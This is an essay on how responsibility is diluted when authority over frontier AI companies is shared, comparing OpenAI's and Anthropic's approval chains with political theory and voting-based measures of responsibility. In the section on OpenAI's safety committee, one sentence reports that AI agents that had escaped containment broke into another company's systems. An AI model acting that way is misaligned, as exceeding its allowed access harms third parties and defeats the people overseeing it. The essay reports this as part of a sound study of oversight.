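# Diffused responsibility when decision authority over an AI company is shared

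## Why authority over an AI company is shared, and what it means to answer for a decision

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. The term comes from the study of government, but the difficulty arises in any large organisation. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, face this difficulty because they divide authority over their most serious decisions among executives, internal safety groups, boards of directors and, in some cases, trusts or nonprofit committees.

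Suppose such a company has a new model ready and its head of product proposes to release it. The safety group tests the model and advises that the release is acceptable if the company first adds four filters against misuse. A board committee with the power to stop any release receives a summary of that advice and raises no objection. An engineering manager, short of time before the launch, leaves two of the filters for a later update, and the head of product does not ask about them. Weeks after the release, criminals use the model to shut down a group of hospitals. It is unclear who answers for the release. The head of product can point to the safety group's advice and the committee's silence. The safety group only advised, and it asked for four filters. The committee members never heard an objection.

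These people and bodies make up an approval chain, the sequence of those who propose, advise on, approve or can block a decision. Companies build such chains, and outsiders press them to, in the hope of catching mistakes that one person would miss and preventing any one person from using the company for private ends. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses the rocket launch as a model. The launch team asks each station in turn for a "go" or "no-go", and a single "no-go" holds the launch. The paper also argues that a company should not be the only judge of whether its own system is safe enough.

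The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 illustrates both the case for dividing authority and the danger of dividing it badly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) notes that one US agency had the conflicting jobs of promoting offshore drilling and regulating it. He thinks promotion would probably have crowded out regulation even without the corruption that had long plagued the agency, which the government later split into three. But at the time of the spill, several agencies shared the oversight of drilling and none had overall authority, which Thompson thinks probably contributed to the disaster.

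There is some evidence of the same problem in companies that work with AI. Some of the product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), usually at larger and more specialised organisations, did nothing about responsible use because they believed other teams were handling it. One was "just trusting" that colleagues had already given their approval. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They coded 25 passages in the papers and 23 in the interviews as describing responsibility diluted by being shared across teams or levels of an organisation. Neither study shows how common this is, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading their counts that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, sensibly but without data, that distributed responsibility supports effective checks when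 roles and powers to intervene are clear, and becomes a weakness when there are gaps between the roles.

### Thompson's argument for personal responsibility

Thompson (1980) named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to assign moral responsibility for it to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group, and he thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

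Thompson describes a hierarchical model, which he associates with the sociologist Max Weber, in which responsibility falls on the person highest in the chain of authority, here the chief executive. Real organisations are not neat chains, and superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, so the model blames people for acts they could not have prevented. It can also protect them. Thompson observed that an official who declares "I accept full responsibility" often gains in standing, because the public sees a leader who does not shift blame to others, and that the ritual tends to end inquiry into what everyone else did. A chief executive could accept full responsibility for the hospital attack, keep the job, and leave the two missing filters uninvestigated.

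The collective model holds every member equally responsible, or charges the organisation itself. Its weakness is that it does not distinguish degrees of responsibility, so a safety researcher who protested against the launch would be treated the same as the manager who left out the filters. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) does not object to fining or condemning an organisation, but he objects to stopping there, because individuals will bear many of the consequences anyway and will have to carry out any reform.

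His alternative is personal responsibility, which holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these two conditions is mostly a matter of deciding which excuses show that one of them is not met.

The ordinary test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act. This test works poorly in organisations because people in them are replaceable. The head of product might say that a deputy would have proposed the same release a week later. If that excuse works for the head of product, it also works for the deputy and everyone else, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore adopts a modified test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had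 no other sufficient act been present. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, because it may be fairly easy to find out who caused the launch to go ahead with two filters instead of four, even if it is hopeless to ask who caused the closure of the hospitals.

A person who passes the causal test is only one factor among many. Thompson says that singling someone out as an important cause requires a judgement about what that person's role demanded. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig and still deserve to be named among its main causes, if the executive neglected a duty.

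Ignorance excuses a person only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and the standard for negligence in a large organisation is fairly demanding. It is enough to show that mistakes of this kind were likely, without showing that the head of product should have foreseen that this manager would drop these filters. Thompson's example of what makes such mistakes likely is a strong incentive to finish a job fast, and a launch date is one. Compulsion can also excuse a person, but officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. A head of product who blames competitors for the launch date may have been under real pressure, but could still have delayed the launch, or launched with fewer features and all four filters.

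Thompson's argument is a strong reply to people who use complexity to excuse everybody. But he concedes that even after an investigator has assigned each individual a fair share of the blame, the harm may far exceed the sum of what those individuals did. His later work therefore turns to responsibility for how organisations are designed. The argument also assumes that an investigator can find out who did what.

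### Hamilton against councils, and the case for them

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposal for a single United States president against people who wanted several executives or a president bound to a council. One of his weightiest objections to both alternatives was that they conceal faults and destroy responsibility. When a measure goes wrong under a shared executive, he argued, the participants accuse each other so plausibly that the public cannot tell who was responsible. An executive can say "I was overruled by my council", and few people will take the trouble to check. One of his examples was his home state of New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council's members, they blamed his nominations, and the people never learned whose influence had prevailed.

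Hamilton distinguished responsibility to censure from responsibility to punishment. He thought censure was more important because people in positions of public trust prove unworthy of it far more often than they commit crimes. The distinction applies to the release, since leaving out two filters is unlikely to be a crime. Much therefore depends on whether the directors, the staff and the public can work out whom to stop trusting.

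Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 70 that a small council does not protect against an ambitious leader. An artful leader could easily unite a council of the size people had suggested, six to a dozen members, and their joint influence would then be more dangerous than one person's. A lone executive at least attracts suspicion. The warning applies to a company that has few directors, all of whom owe their seats to the chief executive.

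The case for councils starts from the maxim Hamilton was attacking, that power is safer in several hands than in one. Hamilton partly agreed with it. He wrote that in a legislature, disagreement and delay often promote deliberation and check the excesses of a majority. He wanted them kept out of the executive mainly because divided command is slow, especially in war. That objection is weaker against a board committee that reviews model releases, since a company can usually survive a week's delay. But his point about concealment applies as much to a company as to a republic.

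In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill tried to keep the benefit of many minds without hiding who was responsible. He held that requiring several officials to concur weakens responsibility without abolishing it. Each of them joined in the act and none can deny it, but public blame shrinks when people share it. He thought a board that votes by majority behind closed doors is much worse, because nobody knows who voted for what. He would accept such a board only where giving one minister full discretion would be worse still. Many people would say that this is true of a frontier AI company's most dangerous decisions.

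Mill's preferred arrangement came from the East India Company's councils in India. Members gave their opinions, and those who disagreed recorded their reasons. The Governor-General could overrule even a unanimous council, but had to record his reasons. Everyone could later see what each member had advised, and one person answered for the decision. Mill had spent his career at the company and praised it lavishly, so his praise should be discounted somewhat. A bigger problem is that his scheme leaves the final decision to the chief. It makes it easier to see who was at fault, but does little to restrain the chief.

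### Five senses of responsibility

Arguments about who is responsible for a release easily confuse different questions. Philosophers and lawyers have drawn up several lists of the meanings of "responsible". According to *Turning the tide or surfing the wave?*, Hart influenced many of these lists. Five meanings matter here.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The head of product, the engineering manager, the silent committee and the criminals all have it, as does the engineer who trained the model competently and did nothing wrong.

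Moral blame requires the knowledge and freedom that Thompson's second condition describes, as well as a causal contribution. The engineering manager, who knew about the filters and left them out, is a candidate for blame, and so is the head of product, who should have asked. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that sharing a wrong with more people does not reduce the blame each deserves, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, one more person pushing does not make the others less guilty. Other philosophers assign blame by degree of contribution, but they too deny that there is a fixed amount to divide. Mill's claim that blame shrinks when people share it is therefore best read as describing how the public behaves. Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for cases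 where a group brings about an outcome for which no individual member can be held responsible.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. Even a blameless person can have this duty. The chair of the committee should be able to tell the full board why the committee let the release pass, and may have a good explanation. Accountability is answerability plus possible consequences for the person who must answer. This follows the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, used by Nguyen and colleagues, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on the difference, arguing that a written record of who decided provides answerability, but that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

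A person or company is legally liable when a court or regulator can order them to pay compensation or impose a penalty on them. If the hospitals sue and win, the company may have to pay even if no single employee deserves much blame. An employee who does deserve a lot of blame may owe the hospitals nothing.

A forward-looking duty concerns what a person must ensure from now on. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* describes the legal contrast between retrospective responsibility, which is the basis for blame and punishment, and prospective responsibility, which consists of duties to prevent bad outcomes and produce good ones. The most telling gap in the example may be a missing prospective duty. The safety group was responsible for recommending filters and the engineers for building them, but nobody was responsible for confirming before launch that all four were in place. If somebody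 had held that duty, the filters might have gone in, and if they had not, the later inquiry could have started with that person.

### Advising, approving, vetoing and appointing

What someone can fairly be asked to answer for depends on the power they held. Four kinds of power are common in approval chains, and they differ most in what happens when the holder does nothing.

| Power | In the release example | If the holder does nothing | What the holder answers for |
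|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: giving an opinion that the decider may disregard | The safety group recommends four filters | The release can go ahead | The quality and honesty of the opinion |
| Approval: giving a consent without which the decision cannot take effect | A rule might require the committee to sign before any release | The release waits | Having consented |
| Veto: stopping a decision alone | The committee can halt the release by objecting | The release goes ahead | Having let it pass |
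| Appointment: choosing or removing the people who hold the other powers | The full board picks the committee's members and the chief executive | The same people stay in post | The choice of people, and keeping them |

Approval and veto both let the holder stop a decision, but they leave different evidence. The committee in the example held a veto and stayed silent. Its members may have studied the summary and agreed, or none of them may have opened it. If the company had required the committee's approval, a named person would have had to sign. Silence is still not a complete defence for the holder of a veto, because Thompson's causal condition covers omissions as well as acts.

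According to *The Responsibility of Advisers* (Thompson, 2004), people usually assume that advisers bear no responsibility for decisions taken on their advice, unless they deceived the decider or did something similar. Thompson criticises the three main grounds for this assumption: that the adviser did not cause the outcome, did not intend it, or was merely filling a role. He argues that each treats one feature of the relationship as the whole test. On his view, the safety group could not clear itself just by pointing out that it had no power to decide, though its request for four filters would count heavily in its favour.

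Labelling a group's power "advisory" or a "veto" can also mislead. An advisory safety group has a veto in practice if executives always follow its advice, while a group that would never dare to use its formal veto has little more than an advisory role. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. They regard a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

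The power to appoint is the easiest of the four to overlook, because whoever holds it may never see the release. If the chief executive can replace a committee's members, the committee's veto is weaker than it appears in its charter. To check whether a supervisor is really independent, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

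## Who decides what at OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both let executives decide whether to release a model, but give some power over those executives to a body that is supposed to protect the public. A committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can stop a release, while the main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to choose directors. The Trust usually hears about a decision after the executives have made it.

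### How OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company the nonprofit controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. OpenAI Group does the research and sells the products, so the approval chain for a new model starts there.

Staff first test the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It promises to apply such safeguards to a Critical model during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

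The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. According to OpenAI, this guidance goes to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". The group is therefore advisory, like the safety group in the hospital example.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), executives brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board can then delay a launch until their concerns are resolved. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In 2024 the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.

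It is hard to say which rules govern these decisions at OpenAI because the company has two frameworks. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and advocates who regard OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, found that the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, was still in effect in September 2026. But in May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and with a European code of practice. The newer framework largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also lacks the older one's provision making the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework, but the group's role appears to rest on the older one, which carries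 no such penalties.

The older framework also predates the present structure, and does not mention the two current OpenAI entities or the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model became Critical, because the existing text specifies no safeguards for such a model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and began preparing another version of the framework. Not For Private Gain report that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, before it had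 published the new rules. People at every stage of the chain were therefore making decisions about Astra without the standards OpenAI had promised to set beforehand.

### What the attorneys general required

The Foundation's powers come mainly from two agreements of October 2025. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit business as a PBC, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. Delaware had a say because the nonprofit is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments.

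Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the OpenAI Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the board's written consent for certain decisions, including changing its mission or selling itself. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance shareholders' interests with other interests.

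The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the directors regularly get. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the thresholds in OpenAI's own framework would permit the release.

The California agreement also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. This could mean that the committee must approve each action, or only that it can block one. If it must approve each release, its members have consented to every model OpenAI has launched since the agreement and must be able to explain why. The contract between the Foundation and the company would presumably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published it or the board resolution that defines the committee's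 authority. OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has to consider, say, a change to how the company monitors its models during training.

OpenAI has to answer to the attorneys general as well as to its own boards. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a change in who controls the company. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute over the agreement. These arrangements come close to accountability in Bovens's sense, but the public does not know how often the meetings take place or what anyone says at them.

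The public is supposed to get a report at least once a year on the company's progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found that none had appeared by September 2026, about a month before the first was due. The agreement does not require the report to cover the committee's work, so even a report published on time could omit which releases the committee questioned.

### How the committee has used its power

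The best evidence about the committee comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The reference to a final review suggests that releases wait for the committee, though it does not prove that they must.

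Rosenbacke and colleagues look for powers that someone has actually used, and by that standard Kolter's testimony is significant evidence of the committee's authority. But requests that meet no resistance are an easy test of that authority. Kolter did not describe the committee holding out against executives who were determined to launch, and as its chair he has some interest in presenting it as effective. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

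A bigger concern is that the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026 every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, and Bret Taylor chaired both boards. If the company's board had ignored a warning about a model, the people entitled to demand an explanation, and to dismiss the directors if it was a poor one, would have been almost exactly the same people. The Foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and an earlier nonprofit board briefly removed Altman in 2023, but this power is not much of a check when directors hold it over themselves. Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to feature on OpenAI's website, which Not For Private Gain regards as a possible conflict of interest.

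The attorneys general had foreseen some of this. They required annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which seems unlikely to change much. They also required that within a year at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. After the September review, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee, making him the second separate director the agreements require. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano has technical knowledge that few directors have. He led research on aligning AI with human interests at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, but will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

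Two well-qualified people may still be unable to oversee a company of this size. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In his testimony, Taylor described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". If that is how the work is divided, the committee depends on executives for most of its information. In July 2026, after earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents, some of them broke into another company's systems. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures before the break-in.

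### How Anthropic releases a model

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Its equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Much of the process centers on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company describes the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them.

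Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any model development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

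Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. Anthropic's policy also makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions.

It is easier to say who made a decision at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's arrangement looks a little like the one Mill admired in India, except that Mill's councillors gave their opinions before the Governor-General acted. Anthropic's directors and trustees normally receive the file after the decision is final. They can criticise the decision then, but it is too late to prevent it, so they would have to reverse it.

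The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and handles reports of violations. This makes it clear whom to question, but it puts a lot of trust in one employee, who presumably works for the chief executive. The procedure for approving Risk Reports does not cover disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

As a rule, the board and the Trust hear about decisions afterwards, with one important exception. Both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Either can therefore veto the report by withholding approval. In this analysis, Anthropic concedes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but argues that its models add little to the danger because other developers would create most of it anyway. This is a sensible place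 for a check, because "someone else would have done it" is a tempting excuse. The check's weak point is that somebody has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would then need approval.

The Trust can also require an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory if the report covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that a report omits too much, and the others cannot block the declaration.

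### The Trust and the founders after the listing

Anthropic set up the Trust in its present form in 2023 as a group of up to five people with no financial interest in the company. In its original announcement, Anthropic said it expected the board to make the important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day business. The Trust would influence decisions through the directors it chose. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and executives on critical decisions.

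The company's stock market listing in November 2026 kept this arrangement and added a new source of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing before the share sale, the Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors but has no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, in which the founders have a majority, elects the other three. One of the Trust's four choices needs an additional approval.

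Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the founders' share follows the split among the public's votes. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

A body entitled to choose most of a company's directors may still lack a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, shortly before the filing. The Trust was entitled to four directors, but one had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left the Trust with three of the six sitting directors, and under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive would normally break a tie. By leaving the seat empty for months, the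 trustees gave up the majority that is the Trust's main power.

It is not entirely clear who could overrule or abolish the Trust. Its original design allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) reported on a law paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but identified this provision as a key difference between them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only if the employees don't side with the founders.

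The trustees answer to very few people. They serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely, and they choose new trustees after notifying or consulting the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the Trust, say in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it can request any information reasonably appropriate to its purpose, though the company may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. They also say that the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can sue to enforce the Trust's terms. They don't mention anyone with that right who acts for the public, as the attorneys general do at OpenAI. In early October 2026, neither the agreement governing the Trust nor a voting agreement that might affect how it chooses directors was public. loops notes that the Trust does not have to make any public filings.

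The table lists the main powers at both companies. A dash means the published rules give that person or body no such power.

| Person or body | Proposes or advises | Approves or stops | Appoints or dismisses | Must explain itself to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards | – | – | Executives |
| Executives | Brief the committee on safety tests | Make the company's final decision | Staff | Company board; California attorney general's office (content of meetings not public) |
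| Company board | – | Oversees executives; may consider only the mission on safety | Chief executive | Foundation board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Asks for information and safeguards | Has an "effective approval right" (contract not public); can halt a release | – | Foundation board |
| Foundation board | – | Must consent to a change of mission or a sale of the company | Company directors | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
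| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Proposes changes to the policy | Approves Risk Reports with the chief executive | – | Board and Trust, after the decision |
| Chief executive | – | Approves Risk Reports with the officer | Staff | Board and Trust, after the decision |
| Board | Gives its views on outside reviewers | Must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive | Trust and shareholders, who elect its members |
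| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Advises board and executives | Must approve the same Risk Reports, and the choice of outside reviewers | Four of seven directors; new trustees | Company and some large shareholders, who can enforce its terms (agreement not public in early October 2026) |
| Founders' jointly owned company | – | Casts 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | Three of seven directors | – |

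### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. If it could not make a model safe enough, it would have had to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, ended that promise.

Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it intends to do in any case from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also makes some commitments that apply only if relevant competitors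 are doing the same.

The argument is reasonable, but the change makes the company harder to hold to account. Under the old policy, an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had met its own standard. Now the outsider often has to judge a long argument about risks, benefits and competitors.

The policy describes the change as something that "we" decided. It does not state who proposed the change, how any director voted or whether anyone objected. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the most likely source of the proposal, because proposing updates to the policy is one of the officer's duties.

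The Trust's role is just as unclear. Its special share gave it no vote on company policy, so its formal recourse would have been to replace the directors it had chosen, who were not yet a majority of the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates their majority to April 14, seven weeks after the policy changed. Nothing in the new policy shows whether the trustees supported it, argued against it or had little to do with it. Two of the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined after February, so they could not answer for the Trust's conduct at the time.

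The Trust did gain a power in version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to proceed that relies on marginal risk. Anthropic thus replaced a rule that would have applied automatically with a requirement for approval by two bodies. This may well lead to better decisions in hard cases. But if Anthropic one day goes ahead with a model that it considers dangerous, the chief executive, the officer, the directors and the trustees will all have agreed to it, and each will be able to point to the others' approval.

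Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. For at least three of these revisions, it published a marked-up copy showing exactly which words changed. But the public cannot tell whose influence prevailed, as with the New York appointments that Hamilton complained about.

### Companies that founders control

At some of their rivals, one person has enough votes to settle most of these questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of the shareholder vote because Meta has more than one class of shares, which lets founders sell stock to the public without giving up control. This structure has become common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class.

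If Meta releases a dangerous model, it is fairly clear that Mark Zuckerberg could have prevented it. Subordinates may have hidden problems from him, so the problem of many hands remains, but he cannot plausibly say that a board or a trust forced the decision on him. Directors could in theory dismiss him afterward, but he has the votes to replace them. He therefore resembles Hamilton's single executive, except that the other shareholders cannot vote him out.

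Anthropic's founders have less power than this, because their votes elect only three of the seven directors and they must agree among themselves to use those votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. That could help executives delay a profitable model, but it would equally help them release one over shareholders' objections. If they did, the directors chosen by the Trust would be the only people inside the company's structure with a clear power to intervene.

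## How voting rules divide responsibility among those who vote

Boards, trusts and committees usually decide by voting, and after a bad decision a member can often say that changing their vote would not have changed the outcome. Philosophers disagree about how much this excuses them. Thompson thought it is hard to identify who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision. Philip Pettit went further and argued that a group can be responsible for a decision even if none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think both conclusions are too hasty, since much depends on the voting rule.

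### How close each vote came to deciding the matter

People usually treat causation as all or nothing, so that a vote either helped cause the result or did not. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish a 6–5 election win from an 11–0 win. At 6–5, each of the six winning votes was pivotal, meaning that changing that vote alone would have changed the result. At 11–0, no vote was pivotal, yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody caused the victory.

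They solve this by counting the fewest other votes that would have to change to make a person's vote pivotal. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In a 6–5 vote, k is zero for each winning voter, so each has degree 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter has degree 1/6. People who voted for the losing side have degree 0.

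If all five members of a committee vote the same way on whether to release a model, each member's share of responsibility depends heavily on how many yes votes the rule requires.

| Yes votes needed for release | Each member's degree if all five vote yes | Each member's degree if all five vote no |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/5 | 1 |
| Three (majority) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Five (unanimity) | 1 | 1/5 |

If all five members vote yes and one yes is enough, a member's vote becomes pivotal only after the other four switch to no, so k is 4. Under majority rule two others must switch, so k is 2, and under unanimity k is 0. In general, k is the number of yes votes cast minus the number required. Yes votes beyond the required number, rather than committee size itself, therefore dilute responsibility for a release.

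Shared vetoes work like the unanimity rule. If five people can each stop a release and all of them let it through, each has degree 1, and none can say that the others would have released the model anyway. But if three of the five refuse, each refuser has degree 1/3, because the other two would have to relent before that person's refusal alone blocked the release. This arrangement is reasonable if the main fear is a dangerous release. But a refusal can also do harm, for instance when the new model would fix a security flaw in one that customers already use. Each of the three refusers could then truthfully say that the release would have been blocked even without their refusal.

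The holder of a veto is often a body rather than a person. Suppose a board of seven, deciding by majority, approves a release 7–0. The board was pivotal, but a single director would have become pivotal only after three colleagues had switched, so each director has degree 1/4. Had the vote been 4–3, each of the four would have had degree 1. Every body in an approval chain can therefore be fully pivotal while most of the individuals in those bodies have a degree well below 1. For example, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree to an Anthropic Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, each of them has degree 1 whenever it goes through, while a director in a majority larger than needed has less.

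Votes can also be unequal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter holds eight votes and has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the winner's victory. Another voter has degree 1/2, because that voter would become pivotal if the first split the eight votes evenly. As long as Anthropic's founders cast their majority of the general shareholder vote as one block, no change in how the other shareholders vote could make any of them pivotal. The founders' company then has degree 1 for the result of an ordinary majority vote, and every other shareholder has degree 0.

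Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. A component with degree 1 is critical, so an engineer who wants a robust system tries to keep the degrees low. If any one of three components is enough to produce the desired result, each has degree 1/3 and the system survives the failure of two. Five reviewers with a veto each are robust in the same way, because they stop a dangerous model even if four of them miss the danger, provided the fifth finds it and objects. The redundancy that makes shared vetoes safe also dilutes each reviewer's responsibility for a refusal.

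The measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility, according to Chockler (2016) in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, but it does not measure guilt. Chockler and Halpern left out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they consider necessary for moral judgement, and they define blame separately to account for what the person knew. Their example is President Truman, who was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. Similarly, a director whose degree of responsibility is 1 may have made a sensible decision on good evidence.

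### Who could have prevented the outcome

Under a stricter test, a person is responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome no matter what everyone else did. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) applies this test to the launch procedure for American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch alone.

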